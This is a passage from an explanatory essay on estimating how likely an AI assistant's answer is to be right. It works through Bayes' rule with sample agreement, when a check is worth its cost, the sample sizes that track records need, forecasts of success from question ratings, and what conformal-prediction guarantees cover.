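Anyone can check a quotation by searching the source for the words. This exposes an invented quotation, but not a genuine one that doesn't fit the question. The row for $26,000 also contains $2,891, the tax for a single person. An assistant that gave the office worker this figure would be quoting the IRS accurately, but she is a head of household and would overpay by $99.

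### Combining the record with a signal

Many answers can't be checked quickly, so the user has to estimate how likely they are to be right. Both the track record and a per-query signal can help, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them.

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time on questions of a certain kind. The user draws several samples for each question and notes whether they agree. They agree on 85% of the questions the assistant gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, that gives:

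| Samples | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 765 | 30 | 795 | 96% |
| Disagree | 135 | 70 | 205 | 66% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

So agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to 96%, and disagreement lowers it to 66%. The calculation is shorter in odds. The track record gives odds of 9 to 1. Agreement multiplies them by 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8, and disagreement multiplies them by 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21.

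The record still matters, because the signal only adjusts it. Here is the effect of the same signal on assistants with different records:

| Chance of a right answer from the record alone | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81% | 24% |
| 80% | 92% | 46% |
| 90% | 96% | 66% |
| 98% | 99% | 91% |

Even when its samples disagree, the 98% assistant is more likely to be right than the 60% assistant is when its samples agree. Someone who looked only at whether the samples agree would choose the answer that is less likely to be right.

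A user who has a second signal, such as stated confidence, is safer counting how often past answers with both signals were right than multiplying the odds again. Suppose the assistant reports high confidence in 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, which would double the odds. Multiplying again would raise the chance of a right answer from 96% after agreement to 98% after agreement and high confidence. But if the assistant is always confident when its samples agree, its confidence adds nothing and the correct figure is still 96%. Multiplying twice would then be another case of correlation neglect.

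### When is a check worth its cost?

A 96% chance of being right may or may not be good enough, depending on what an error would cost. Suppose an error costs 100 and a check that finds and corrects every error costs 5. If the answer has a chance q of being right, acting on it unchecked costs 100 × (1 − q) on average. That is less than 5 when q is above 95%. In general, the user should act without checking when:

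q > 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an error)

In the example, agreement between the samples raises the chance that the answer is correct to just above this threshold, so the user should check only when the samples disagree. The table compares average costs per answer.

| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always check | 0 | 5 | 5 |
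| Check only when samples disagree | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The signal saves about 1 per answer compared with always checking. If drawing and comparing the extra samples costs more than that, the user should skip them and check every answer.

A signal is useful only if it can change what the user does. With these numbers, a user whose checks cost less than 3.8 should check every answer, even when the samples agree, and a user whose checks cost more than 34 should never check, even when the samples disagree. The office worker can look up her tax in a minute, so she has little reason to open five chats first. The same is true of anyone for whom an error could do serious harm, such as a nurse asking about the dose of a dangerous drug.

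### The signal needs a track record too

A serious objection is that the signal also depends on a track record. The figures of 85% and 30% can come only from past cases in which someone found out whether the answer was right, but the user wanted a signal because a track record was a poor guide to the next answer.

That record is also hard to build. Suppose someone labels 500 of the assistant's answers as right or wrong. With 90% accuracy, only about 50 of them will be wrong, and only those 50 carry information about how often samples agree on a wrong answer. The standard error of the 30% is therefore:

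√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.065, or about 6 percentage points

The true figure could easily be anywhere from 17% to 43%. At 17%, an answer on which the samples agree has a 98% chance of being right. At 43%, it has slightly less than a 95% chance, and the user should check it. So 500 labeled answers aren't quite enough to decide what to do in the example. The mistake would be small, though, because even at 43%, checking only after disagreement would cost about 5.3 per answer instead of 5. Bringing the standard error down to 2 points takes about 5,000 labeled answers.

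A user has little chance of doing this alone. Fifty checked answers would contain about five errors, which is far too few. The problem is worse with more accurate assistants, because 500 answers from a 98% accurate assistant contain only about ten errors. Repeating the same few questions wouldn't help much, since repeats of one question count for much less than separate questions.

### Why it can still be a better record

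The objection is correct, but the two records differ in quality. A user remembers an assistant's answers to perhaps a few dozen questions, and unnoticed errors count as successes. A company or research group can pool thousands of questions and compare every answer with a key, so its record doesn't depend on anyone noticing errors. It can also test one version of a model at a time and repeat the test for each new version, whereas a user's memory mixes results from several versions.

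The signal's record also supports a more specific forecast. From an ordinary record, the user can only forecast the same 90% chance of being right for every answer, but from the signal's record they can forecast 96% for one recognizable group and 66% for another. Both figures are still averages, and the 96% group contains 30 wrong answers that look just like the 765 right ones, but the user now knows which fifth of the answers most needs checking.

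External checks have track records too, and Lean's checkers have had bugs. But a checking program applies the same rules every time, so what people learn about it stays true until someone changes the program. Its past results are therefore a much better guide to its next result than an assistant's past answers are to its next answer.

The signal's record can become useless when the kind of question changes. Suppose the user moves from routine tax questions to unusual ones, and the assistant is right on only 60% of these. Its samples still agree on 85% of its right answers, but they also agree on 60% of its wrong ones because it often repeats the same mistake. When the samples agree, an answer now has a 68% chance of being right, but a user relying on the old record will believe the chance is 96% and act without checking. With the costs above, acting on each of these answers will cost 32 on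 average, compared with 5 for a check.

Changes this large do happen. In the medical tests described earlier, unanimous answers were usually right on standard questions but usually wrong on questions written to challenge experts. A published error rate is therefore of little use without a description of the questions used to measure it.

### Predicting success from the question

If success depends so much on the kind of question, it may be possible to predict it from the question itself. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried this with 15 language models and 16,108 questions:

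1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. They cover demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.
2. The model under test answers the questions, and the researchers record which answers are right.
3. A statistical program learns which combinations of ratings go with success for that model.
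4. For a new question, the program uses the ratings to estimate the model's chance of success.

The program uses each model's actual results to learn how much each demand matters. Although human psychology inspired many of the scales, the program doesn't assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI.

The table gives the AUROC of the forecasts, averaged over the models with more weight on the accurate models. One rival method was a language model trained on the text of the questions, and the other used a numerical summary of the words in the questions.

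| Questions | From the ratings | From the text, by a trained model | From a summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A model's average accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.5 in every row, because it gives the same forecast for every question. The ratings did much better, even on new benchmarks. But their forecasts got worse on unfamiliar questions, and the drop was largest for reasoning models, which are most like current assistants. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, which would have shown where the strongest models fail. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the test would need repeating on current ones.

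Ratings of the task may also miss what matters. *Beyond the high score* (2025) used similar ratings to predict the scores of AI agents that several teams had submitted, and the predictions were poor for some agents.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would give only pᵢ, the chance of success on that question, so a user could still combine it with a signal from the answer itself. If the forecast is 75%, agreement among samples raises it to 89%, still below a 95% threshold for acting. This calculation assumes that samples agree on hard questions as often as on easy ones. If they don't, someone has to measure agreement separately for each level of difficulty, which splits the 50 labeled errors into even smaller groups.

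### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that turn a rough signal into a guaranteed limit on the error rate. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, apply it to texts that contain many claims. With 99 texts and a target of 90%, the basic method works like this:

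1. Split each text into single claims, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and give every claim an uncertainty score.
2. Label the claims true or false.
3. For each text, find the highest cutoff that would remove every false claim. Claims with scores above the cutoff go, and the rest stay.
4. Choose a cutoff strict enough for 90 of the 99 texts.
5. In a new text, delete every claim with a score above that cutoff.

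To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose we rank all 100 texts, including the new one, by how strict a cutoff each needs to remove all its false claims. If the new text comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The chosen cutoff is strict enough for 90 of those places, so there is a 90% chance that no false claim remains in the new text.

This argument holds even if the uncertainty score is poor, but the method then keeps to the limit by deleting many true claims along with the false ones. With fewer than nine labeled texts, it can guarantee 90% only by deleting everything.

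The guarantee also depends on the labels. Rubashevskii and colleagues had GPT-4o label the claims in their experiments with long texts, so the limit applies to claims that GPT-4o would label false. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the text, the false claim can stay in.

The biggest limitation for someone with a single answer is that the 90% is an average over texts. In one experiment, the researchers set a single cutoff for texts about inventions and texts about landmarks. It met the target for the two groups combined, but it was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. Their improved method adjusts the cutoff for each request based on data from similar ones, which brought both groups closer to the target.

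*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual request without strong assumptions. The labeled texts are answers to other requests, so applying their error rate to the current request requires an assumption.

Conformal methods can also return a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a set with several answers as a sign of uncertainty, a set with one answer as a sign of confidence, and an empty set as a sign that the case is too unusual to classify.

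Single answers can be right less than 90% of the time even when the method's guarantee holds. Suppose the method returns one answer for 60 questions out of 100 and several answers for the other 40. If the single answers are right 52 times and the larger sets contain the right answer 38 times, the method meets its 90% target. But the single answers, which a user would act on, are right only 87% of the time.

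An average may be enough for a company that publishes thousands of AI-written product descriptions and can budget for correcting one in ten. But the office worker needs one tax figure, and a 90% guarantee over all tax questions could hold even if the assistant was wrong on every question that depends on the printed table, as long as those questions made up no more than a tenth of the total.
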